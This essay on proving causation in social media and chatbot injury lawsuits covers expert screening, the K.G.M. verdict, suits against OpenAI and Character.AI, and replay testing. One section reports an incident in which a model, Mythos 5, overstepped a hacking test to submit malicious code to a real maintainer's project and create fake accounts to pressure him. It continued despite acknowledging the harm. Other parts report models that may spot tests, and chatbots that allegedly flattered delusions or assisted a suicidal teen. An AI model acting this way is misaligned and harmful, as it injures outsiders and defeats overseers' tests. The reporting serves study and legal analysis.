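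A court could avoid some of Pointer's difficulties by giving candidates a written form that lists the companies with their subsidiaries and investors. The form would ask whether candidates have worked for, held shares in, or received research grants or free computing from any of them. The court should screen the panel's assistants as well, and name someone panellists can report new ties to. It should also warn candidates before they accept that lawyers may read their notes. If no qualified machine-learning specialist is free of ties, the court could hire one who discloses them. The other panellists would design the tests, the specialist would run them, and both sides could check the results.

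One of Pointer's panellists suggested keeping lists of pre-screened experts, which would save months. A more ambitious idea is a permanent science court, in which scientists judge the evidence. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* reports the objections that such a court would give too much power to a few people and would judge the science apart from the rest of the case, and it favours temporary panels with changing members. Temporary panels seem right for AI, since a permanent panel would be an obvious target for companies seeking influence and its members' knowledge would soon be out of date.

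#### When the model changes

Developers often replace a model within months, so it could be gone before a panel has all its members. Pointer's 1994 worry about fast-moving science applies much more strongly here. When he did appoint a panel, a commentator in Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims Part 22* (1997) warned that its work "ages quickly".

Replacing a model matters less for people who have already been hurt, because their claims concern the old model, and the panel can still test it if the developer has kept a copy. As soon as the first suit arrives, the judge should therefore order the developer to preserve the model, its instructions, its filters and the relevant logs. The logs are needed because a copy of the model alone does not show what it told a particular user.

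It is harder to know whether the findings apply to people who used a later version. The panel could tie its conclusions to behaviour instead of a product name. It might find, for example, that psychosis is more common among users whose chatbot agrees with their delusions for weeks, and publish a test of how often a model does this. The finding would probably still apply to a new version that did this just as often, but plaintiffs would need new evidence if the new version did it a tenth as often. Delaware's supreme court insisted in the Zantac cases that experts address the product itself, and such a test could connect the finding about behaviour to the particular chatbot.

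Deadlines would help too. The panel could aim to report within a year, as most of Pointer's panellists thought possible, and issue interim findings on the versions with the most claims. The parties could agree to be bound, as DuPont and the residents were, but with a right to reopen the question if a much larger study appeared. A federal judge probably could not bind them without their consent, because they have a right to a jury. They are most likely to agree early, while both sides still think they might win.

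## What juries and judges have done in social media and chatbot cases

Social media lawsuits are the closest guide to how courts will handle chatbot cases. In both kinds of case, a young person typically blames months or years of use for a mental illness that has many other possible causes. The coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles has more than 1,600 plaintiffs, according to The Washington Times (2026), and a federal judge in Oakland, California, is overseeing thousands of other cases. Only one of these social media cases appears to have produced a verdict on whether the platforms harmed a particular person.

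### How judges treated the experts

The main defendants are Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and the companies behind YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. They asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. In September 2025 she let ten testify. Under *Sargon*, she could exclude speculation but could not choose between competing expert opinions.

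The companies' broadest argument relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. For example, a girl who develops an eating disorder after years on Instagram cannot sue Meta if photographs of very thin models, which are content, made her ill, but she can sue if the cause was endless scrolling, a design feature that kept her on the app for hours every night. The companies said the experts could not separate the effects of content and design, because people scroll compulsively only when there is content to look at.

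Kuhl replied that a company can be liable when its design was a substantial factor in the harm, even if the girl would have stayed well with different content. An expert on general causation has to show only that the design can cause such harm, not that content can't. The jury has to separate the effects of design and content for a particular plaintiff. Kuhl compared this to an employee who becomes depressed after an unlawful firing while she is also getting divorced. Jurors have to decide how much of her depression the employer caused.

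Separating the effects of a platform's design from those of its content is harder than separating the effects of a firing from those of a divorce. A firing and a divorce are distinct events, and most jurors have some idea of how each affects people. Teenagers always encounter a platform's design and content together, and jurors have never seen one without the other.

Kuhl also drew a doubtful conclusion from the many studies that found a correlation between social media use and poor mental health without focusing on any type of content. She thought these studies tended to suggest that the design was responsible. But a study that ignores content measures the average effect of everything its participants saw. Suppose scrolling by itself harms nobody, but half of teenage users see mostly posts about dieting, which double their risk of an eating disorder, and the other half see nothing harmful.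 The study would still find a relative risk of 1.5 among users as a whole.

A correlation also doesn't show which came first, since depression may lead teenagers to use social media more. Kuhl followed *Garner*, the diesel exhaust case, and treated the step from correlation to cause as a matter for the expert's judgment. The companies pointed instead to *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which a California appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. He had relied on a single trial, even though the researchers who ran it had warned that the result might be a false positive, and he had not considered other studies that found no link. The social media experts had much more research to work with.

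One of them, Gary Goldfield, reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and then applied Hill's list. He also cited brain scans in which receiving "likes" activated areas associated with reward. In one study that followed young people over time, those who checked their accounts most often showed stronger responses in those areas later. Goldfield acknowledged that this research was "still in its infancy" and that journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

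The companies objected that Goldfield had lumped together all the disorders and all the platforms. They cited the acetaminophen cases, in which Judge Cote had criticised experts for analysing autism and ADHD as one. Kuhl thought those cases were different because the plaintiffs alleged only two disorders, while the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of mental and emotional harm. She excluded only Goldfield's opinion about what the companies knew or should have known. Ten months later the Second Circuit reinstated three of the experts Cote had excluded, so the companies' best precedent is now much weaker.

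Kuhl's approach still leaves a gap between evidence about social media in general and evidence about any one product. A study may show that heavy use of several apps makes teenagers anxious without showing that YouTube does. A Delaware judge might have been stricter, since that state's supreme court required experts in the Zantac litigation to address the product itself.

In the federal cases, the court also admitted much of the testimony from the plaintiffs' experts. Malinowski and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, criticise that decision, saying the experts stretched general research on social media to cover particular design features and did not account for other explanations. They contrast the ruling with litigation over valsartan, a blood pressure drug, and over a Sig Sauer pistol, where courts excluded testimony after examining how experts had applied their methods.

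The criticism that the experts did not tie their opinions to particular features is scientifically fair, because the plaintiffs' legal theory depends on design and most of the research does not isolate design's effects. It is less persuasive as evidence that courts screen expert testimony inconsistently, because a state court and a federal court, applying different rules, reached broadly the same result on the same kind of research.

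### The first trial

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley. She began using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 9. She testified that recommended videos and posts, beauty filters and constant notifications had led to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

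Both companies had tried to end the case without a trial. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's November *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl agreed with Google that causation was complex but said the jury had to resolve it. She relied partly on K.G.M.'s testimony that endless scrolling on Instagram had harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, had contributed to her addiction. A plaintiff who can describe how she used an app is still in a poor position to know whether she would have become depressed without it.

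The order also dealt with breach causation. K.G.M. claimed that the companies should have warned users of the danger, so she had to show that a warning would have made a difference. Meta pointed out that she had never read Instagram's terms of service. Her side replied that it wanted large, prominent warnings, and her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the danger. She said this after her daughter had become ill, when it is easy to be sure what one would have done. But no one can test directly what a warning would have changed, and Kuhl left the question to the jury.

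At trial, Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that "not one of her therapists identified social media as the cause" of her problems, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media and that she had used it less as she grew older. According to its records, she had averaged about a minute a day watching YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos, since the feature appeared in 2020.

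The therapists' silence is useful but not decisive evidence, because a therapist may never need to work out what made a patient ill in order to treat her. The one-minute-a-day figure is strong evidence about Shorts, but it doesn't cover the years she spent on the rest of YouTube as a young child.

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions about Meta and to the same seven about YouTube. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, the first two questions were whether the company was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five were about failure to warn: whether Meta knew or should have known of the danger, whether it should have known that users would not realise the danger, whether it failed to warn them, whether a reasonable company would have warned them, and whether the failure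 was a substantial factor in the harm.

The jury reached this verdict in March 2026, after almost eight weeks of trial and more than 40 hours of deliberation. The Daily Journal reports a vote of 10 to 2 on negligence and harm. In California, a civil verdict needs the agreement of only nine of twelve jurors. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, split in the same proportions. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

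Under California law, a "substantial factor" in a harm is a cause of it, though it need not be the only or main one. Colorado Public Radio was therefore slightly misleading when it said that K.G.M. did not have to prove that social media caused her struggles, only that it was a substantial factor.

Jurors used the *Verdict Form* for damages to divide 100% of the responsibility for K.G.M.'s harm between Meta and YouTube. The form had no line for her family, TikTok or anything else in her life. Meta's 70% share therefore means that the jury thought Meta was more responsible than YouTube, not that Instagram caused 70% of her illness.

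The companies learned more from the form than they would have from a general verdict, because it separated negligence from causation and design from warnings. But jurors did not have to specify which feature had harmed her or which of her problems it had caused. If ten jurors blamed Instagram, the form would look the same whether they all agreed on the feature or five blamed endless scrolling and five blamed beauty filters, so an engineer at Meta could not tell from it which feature to change.

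### After the verdict

Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content and not to Instagram itself (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused in June 2026. She noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026). According to a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., Kuhl found that the evidence "was sufficient to support a finding that Instagram design features were a substantial factor". This means only that a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, not that the verdict was right.

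K.G.M. said that beauty filters and recommended posts had made her hate how she looked. Because the jurors were told to ignore content, they had to judge the effect of the recommendations without considering what Instagram had recommended. They may have managed this, but their answers on the verdict form don't show whether they did. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, complains that her lawyers got around Section 230 by treating the platforms as defective products.

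Both companies appealed in July 2026. If an appeals court accepts Meta's Section 230 argument, it could overturn the verdict without ruling on the science.

The second Los Angeles trial would have shown whether another jury would view similar evidence the same way. The plaintiffs, an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi, K.D.B., and a 16-year-old girl, S.J., blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Before the trial, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. The companies saw it as evidence of another cause of the teenagers' conditions, while the plaintiffs had reason to fear that it would distract jurors from the companies' conduct.

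No jury heard the evidence. K.D.B. settled with Meta during jury selection, and Snap, the last defendant, settled with both plaintiffs on November 2 (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). A Kentucky school district had also settled with all four companies before its federal trial that summer. Its suit was the test case for about 1,200 districts that blame social media for the cost of helping troubled pupils. The settlements might suggest that the companies did not expect to win most trials, but a company may also settle a weak claim to avoid publicity or its executives' testimony.

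### The states' cases against Meta

The largest sums have come from cases brought by states. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations in a case about children's mental health and sexual exploitation, resulting in a $375 million penalty. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people and to make several changes, including a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

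That month California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland under their consumer protection laws. The jury was only advisory, and the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, would make the decision (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Meta settled in the second week, before she ruled. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* counts 47 states in the deal, while an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne gives 48 states and a total of up to $18 billion. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient.

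| Case | Amount Meta owes | What the amount depended on |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | $4.2 million, under appeal | A finding that Instagram harmed one woman |
| New Mexico | $942 million | The number of violations and the cost of addressing harm to young people |
| Settlement with the other states | $17 billion to $18 billion | An agreement, with no verdict |

The settlement is about 4,000 times what Meta owes K.G.M. A state that sues over misleading statements or unfair practices usually doesn't have to show why a particular child became ill, so it avoids the hardest causal question. The company still faces a large bill, and in this case it must also change its product. This supports those who would rather not rely on juries to decide why individuals fall ill, although the settlement still required lawsuits by state officials.

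As of December 2026, the evidence on whether juries judge social media consistently is one 10-to-2 verdict.

### Suicide and delusions after talking to a chatbot

The chatbot cases are at an earlier stage than the social media cases. No court appears to have ruled on whether an expert may testify that a chatbot caused someone's injury, and no jury appears to have found that one did. Most public information about these cases comes from the complaints, which set out what the plaintiffs hope to prove, and from the companies' replies.

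Chatbot cases should be easier to prove than K.G.M.'s in one respect. A chatbot's words come from the developer's own model, not another user, so the developer has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230. A jury could then read what the chatbot said to the plaintiff and when, whereas K.G.M.'s jury had to ignore what she saw.

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on the characters, withdrawn from his normal life and grown more depressed, and that one character had urged him to "come home" to it shortly before his death. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

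In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia would have a valid claim if she could prove them. The settlement in January 2026 ended the case before either side had to present its scientific evidence. *Garcia* is therefore an important ruling on whether a chatbot can be a product, but it is not evidence about whether one caused a death.

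If the case had continued, the defendants could have argued that the suicide broke the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, for which others are not liable unless they had a duty to protect the person or drove them to it. This rule fits badly when the plaintiff alleges that the product encouraged the suicide, because the death is then the harm that made the product dangerous. But a court could still apply the rule if a chatbot had only failed to detect that a user was in danger.

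Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, accusing it of rushing its safety tests. Their son had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died in April 2025, aged 16. They allege that he came to confide in ChatGPT about suicide, and that it discouraged him from telling his mother, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a note. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

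OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its reply to the court, it said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had told the chatbot that people close to him ignored his pleas for help, and had been taking more of a medicine known to increase the risk of suicidal thoughts in teenagers. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had misused ChatGPT, citing terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from evading its safeguards.

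Both sides' counts could be accurate, and neither shows whether he would have lived without ChatGPT. The earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's strongest point on causation, since they show that he was at risk before he confided in a chatbot. But they don't defeat the claim by themselves. Tort law generally requires a defendant to take its victim as it finds him, so a company is liable for making a vulnerable person worse. A person can also have suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them, so the plaintiffs can argue that something changed in the last few months.

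The misuse argument is weaker. A developer that knows teenagers use its product can easily foresee that some will ignore the terms of service. If a teenager got around one of OpenAI's safeguards by pretending to write a story, a jury could hold the teenager partly responsible, but it could also decide that OpenAI should have made the safeguard harder to fool.

The Raines' most specific theory is that OpenAI first instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, then later instructed it to keep such conversations going. If true, this helps them show breach causation, because they can point to one decision and ask what the chatbot would have said without it. They would still have to show that a refusal would have led their son to stop or to talk to someone, rather than to look elsewhere.

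Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. One of the three, a Canadian named Allan Brooks, said weeks of conversation had convinced him he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. According to his complaint, he had no history of mental illness. California has since grouped suits over ChatGPT in a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, much like the one Kuhl runs for social media.

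If Brooks's account of his health is right, the defendant cannot blame a prior illness. But a first episode of psychosis or mania has, by definition, no earlier ones, so his good health beforehand does not prove that the chatbot was responsible. His conversations with ChatGPT are better evidence, because they could show whether the delusion began with him or with the chatbot.

The judge in charge of these cases will probably have to decide whether experts can testify that chatbots cause suicide or psychosis. Kuhl's ruling would not bind that judge, but the plaintiffs' lawyers will almost certainly cite it. The plaintiffs' experts will have less research behind them than the social media experts did, but they could study what the chatbot said, and they would not have to explain why the design was to blame rather than the content.

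### Violence against other people

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December, and a separate suit over his death followed. The estate alleges that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg's beliefs that people were plotting against him and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him. Adams was a bystander, so OpenAI cannot say that she misused its product or accepted its terms.

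In her case, the estate must show both that ChatGPT made Soelberg's delusions worse and that he would not have killed her otherwise. A jury that was 70% sure of the first claim, and thought the second was 70% likely if the first was true, would be only 49% sure of both and would have to find for OpenAI. Soelberg had a history of mental health problems, so OpenAI can argue that he might have become violent anyway.

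The suit over his own death has a shorter causal chain, but his conduct counts against it more heavily. Both suits depend on the full record of his conversations. He posted parts of them online, and the estate has complained that OpenAI would not hand over the rest. The excerpts a deluded man chose to publish may well leave out any replies in which ChatGPT told him he was wrong.

A third party's crime plays a larger role in the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman prepare by answering his questions. OpenAI says the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage violence.

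OpenAI has a good answer on but-for causation if a man who was determined to attack could have learned the same things from a search engine as from its chatbot. The plaintiffs have a better argument if his messages made his intentions plain. They could then argue that OpenAI should have alerted the police, but they would have to show that the police would have understood the danger and acted in time. The same messages would also matter for proximate cause, because a crime by someone else usually relieves a defendant of liability unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

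### Medical advice and the states' suits against chatbot companies

Plaintiffs who sue over medical advice allege a simpler causal chain, in which a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice about a drug or a symptom and the person followed it. Developers can reply that they tell users not to rely on chatbots for medical care, that the user left out important facts, or that the illness would have ended the same way without the advice.

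Courts are well equipped to decide whether a delay in treatment caused a death, because doctors have studied most treatments for decades. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he has heartburn, and he dies of a heart attack after waiting six hours. If 20% of such patients die when they go straight to hospital and 60% die when they wait, the delay tripled his risk of death, and there is a 67% chance that he would have lived if he had gone at once. A heart specialist could testify to that without knowing anything about AI. The family would still have to show that he waited because of the chatbot, and the timing of his messages might be enough.

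State attorneys general have begun to sue chatbot companies, as they sued Meta. Utah's 2025 suit against Snap included complaints about My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, accusing it of exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. If Kentucky relies on consumer protection law, as New Mexico did against Meta, it may be able to win penalties without proving that a chatbot caused any particular child's illness, though Character Technologies can still dispute what its chatbots said and how many children they reached. The judge in the New Mexico case has ordered Meta to restrict its AI chatbots for young users.

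## What technical evidence can show about a model's part in an injury

Someone who blames a chatbot for an injury may have a word-for-word record of what it said, and an expert can rerun the same model from the same point in the conversation with one thing changed to see how its response differs. A woman who blamed her illness on breast implants could not relive the same years without them. It is therefore often easier to prove what an AI model did than what silicone did. The model's effect on a person is usually harder to prove than an implant's, because researchers had published about 20 studies of implants and connective tissue disease by 2000, whereas research on chatbots and mental illness has barely begun, and chatbots change far more often than implants did.

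A plaintiff who blames a missing safeguard has to prove a chain with three links:

- The developer's model produced the harmful output.
- The output would not have appeared if the developer had added the safeguard. This is breach causation.
- The output changed what happened, for example by persuading someone to stop taking a medicine.

### How a strong case can still fall short

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with bipolar disorder that he no longer needs his medicine. He stops taking it, has a manic episode and sues the developer for leaving out a filter on medical advice. His expert uses counterfactual replay, rerunning the model on the recorded inputs with one thing changed. She gives the model the conversation up to the harmful reply 1,000 times without the filter and 1,000 times with it. Advice to stop the medicine appears in 30 runs without the filter and 6 with it. The filter would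 have prevented 24 of every 30 such replies, so its absence explains 80% of them. The relative risk formula gives the same answer, since the replies are five times as common without the filter and (5 − 1) / 5 is 80%.

But the man might have stopped taking the medicine anyway. If there is a 50% chance that the reply changed his decision, the chance that the missing filter caused his episode is 80% × 50%, or 40%. He loses, even if nobody disputes that the chatbot sent the reply or that stopping the medicine brought on the episode. To win, he would have to show that the chance the reply changed his decision is above 62.5%.

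If a log shows that the model gave the injured person this advice, it is no defence that the model gives it in only 3% of runs. Without a log, the same figure would help the developer a great deal, because rerunning the model only shows what it might have said.

The 80% also applies only to someone who asks once, and many people return to the same subject repeatedly. If the filter misses 6 replies in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, a user who asks 100 times has a 95% chance of getting the harmful reply at least once without the filter and a 45% chance with it. The missing filter then accounts for only about 53% of such cases.

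| | Missing filter explains the reply | Reply changed his decision | Missing filter caused the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| He asked once | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| He asked once, and there is better evidence of his reasons | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| He asked 100 times, with the same better evidence | 53% | 70% | 37% |

Models choose each word partly at random, so the counts in a replay are uncertain too. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around the 80% is about 52% to 92%. With 10,000 runs at the same rates, it would be about 74% to 85%. The expert only has to run a computer for longer to get a more precise result, whereas implant researchers needed thousands more women and years of follow-up. But extra runs will not correct errors in how she set up the replay.

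### What a faithful replay requires

Besides the conversation itself, the expert needs the version of the model that the user talked to, the developer's hidden instructions, the filters, and anything the chatbot had stored about the user from earlier conversations. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) shows how much the setup matters by comparing the apps that ordinary people use with the interfaces that programmers use to send requests to the same models. One measure was moral sycophancy, or siding with the user in a moral dispute. ChatGPT-5.3 did this in 45% of cases in the app and 20.4% through the programmers' interface. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 38.1% and 22.1%.

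The programmers' interface is convenient for running thousands of replays, but an expert who used it to test ChatGPT would miss more than half of this behaviour. She could not correct the result with a simple multiplier, because the gap does not appear on every measure. ChatGPT scored about 96% for how often it validated the user, with or without the programmers' interface.

If the developer has deleted the old model, the expert can only test a later one, which may behave quite differently. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two releases of Meta's Llama model that had the same base and differed only in their later training. The rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the earlier release to 3.5% in the later one. An expert who could test only the later release would underestimate how sycophantic the earlier one was.

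When a model's weights are published, an expert can always test an exact copy, but the developer has no logs of its use. Investigators might find the conversation on an attacker's computer. Even then, the attacker may have retrained the model or removed its safeguards, and the developer can argue that the attacker would have removed an additional safeguard too.

The expert must also decide where to start the replay. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and reports that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. A replay from the last message tests only what a safeguard would have done at the end, when it may have been too late. If the expert starts from the first message, she has to invent the user's side of the conversation, because he would have replied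 differently to different answers. Another AI model could play the user, but nobody knows how closely its replies would match his.

### The AI Security Institute's replay of its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, carried out a real replay in 2026. That July it had been testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting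 it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the maintainer were part of the exercise. One possible explanation for the attack was that the model had too little information that its target was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the task from the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. Because the task was so long, the model was working from a written summary of what it had done so far. Into this summary the researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that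 the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated the internet's responses. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

When the researchers asked it directly after about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It continued the attack anyway, and only an explicit ban did much to change its conduct.

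| What the researchers added to the summary | Replays in which Mythos 5 continued the attack |
|---|---|
| 16 pieces of information that the target was real | 25 of 25 |
| The same 16, plus a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK" | 3 of 25 |

In a lawsuit, these results would undermine one theory of breach causation and support another. Suppose the maintainer had lost money and blamed the institute for not making clear to the model that outsiders were real. The replays suggest that making that clear would have changed nothing. If the maintainer instead blamed the lack of an explicit ban, the replays suggest that a ban combined with clear information would have prevented 22 of 25 such attacks (88%). With so few runs, the true figure could be from about 69% to 97%.

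An opposing expert could challenge this evidence on several grounds. The researchers replaced misleading words such as "persona" in every version of the summary, so none of the replays began from the exact original record. They put the ban in the summary, although an operator would often put such a rule in the model's instructions, where it might work better or worse. Another AI model judged whether each run continued the attack, and runs that only prepared for an attack counted. The replays also began when Mythos 5 was about to act on its plan, so they do not show whether the same information would have stopped it from forming the plan.

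Replay is also poor at tracing a behaviour to a decision in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They call their evidence for this "relatively indirect", because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. A plaintiff who blamed a training decision would ideally compare the model with one trained differently, but in practice only the developer could train that second model.

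### Why a model's own explanation proves little

A court should distrust a chatbot's explanation of why it gave a piece of advice, and Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer show why. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers do.

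The wording of a question can also change the apparent result. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when questioned separately, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can leave out real-world harm, the issue that matters most, though a jury might treat it as a record of what the model was trying to do. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about such harm. The researchers still found the written reasoning crucial to their investigation. In court, it is probably best used as a source of theories that an expert can test by replay.

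Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model. Researchers can interfere with one part of the network and see whether the output changes, so they don't have to rely on the model's written explanations. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* examined internal components that sycophancy and lying share. Sycophancy fell by about nine-tenths between the two Llama releases, but the overlap hardly changed, from 57 of 72 components to 51 of 72. Interfering with the shared mechanism had a larger effect in the later release, 27 percentage points compared with 10.5 in the earlier one.

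So finding this mechanism in a chatbot would not show that the chatbot often flatters people, let alone that it flattered the plaintiff. An expert could learn more by combining the two methods. If she replayed the harmful conversation with the mechanism switched off and the harmful reply disappeared, she would have good evidence of how the model produced that reply. She would still need to show that the developer could have added a safeguard with the same effect.

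### Safety tests before release

Safety tests are most useful on breach and breach causation, because they show how a model tended to behave and what its developer knew, but not what the model later said to a particular user.

One example is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and soon found that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test that specifically tracked sycophancy and decided to release the update.

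Someone harmed by the update could argue that a careful developer would have run such a test, but would then have to prove that a bad result would have stopped the release. OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts, so it might have overruled another warning. But it began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after the release, once it had seen how people were using the model. Since it acted so quickly on evidence from users, it would probably have acted on a clear test result too.

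Good test results are weaker evidence when a model can tell when it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |
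| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A plaintiff suing over Mythos 5 might offer Mythos 5.1 as proof that Anthropic could have built a safer model, but the figures may not show that Mythos 5.1 is safer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at spotting a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

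### What an update can reveal

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update also created a natural experiment. Millions of people got a more flattering chatbot and lost it a few days later, without choosing either change. Comparing the same users before, during and after the update would largely avoid the problem that people who are already troubled may use chatbots more.

But the comparison would need an enormous number of users. Suppose a disorder begins in 10 of every 100,000 users a year, and 100 million people had the update for five days. About 137 of them would fall ill in that time without the update. If the update raised the risk by a fifth, there would be about 164 cases, and chance could produce a gap of that size. If it doubled the risk, there would be about 274, far too many for chance to explain. Even then, the comparison would miss people who took weeks to become ill, and someone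 would have to link OpenAI's records to medical ones.

A jump in illness would show that something in the update was harmful but not which part. OpenAI had changed how the model used user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. It had added a training signal based on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up, and it thinks the changes together may have caused the sycophancy. For a plaintiff who blames one of these changes, replay on a version of the model without that change would be more useful than a count of illnesses, if OpenAI still has such a version. It may, because it says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them.

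### What studies of chatbot users have found

Even perfect evidence about a model would not show how its words affect people. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) finds relatively little research on how chatbot use affects mental health compared with not using one. The most serious claims rest mainly on individual cases. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital because she was having delusions and hallucinations. They had found thousands of messages on her phone, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. The log shows the conversations began well before the hospital visit, but she also had a cold, a slight fever and a week of total insomnia, and the hospital investigated physical causes extensively.

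*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes another case, in which a chatbot appeared to reinforce a man's delusions and contradict medical advice. The doctors attributed his mania to a substance he had taken. A developer would emphasise this in court, although the chatbot could still have made the episode worse or longer. Press accounts are weaker evidence than either case. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of such accounts, warns that their descriptions of people depending on chatbots come from journalists and relatives, not validated measures.

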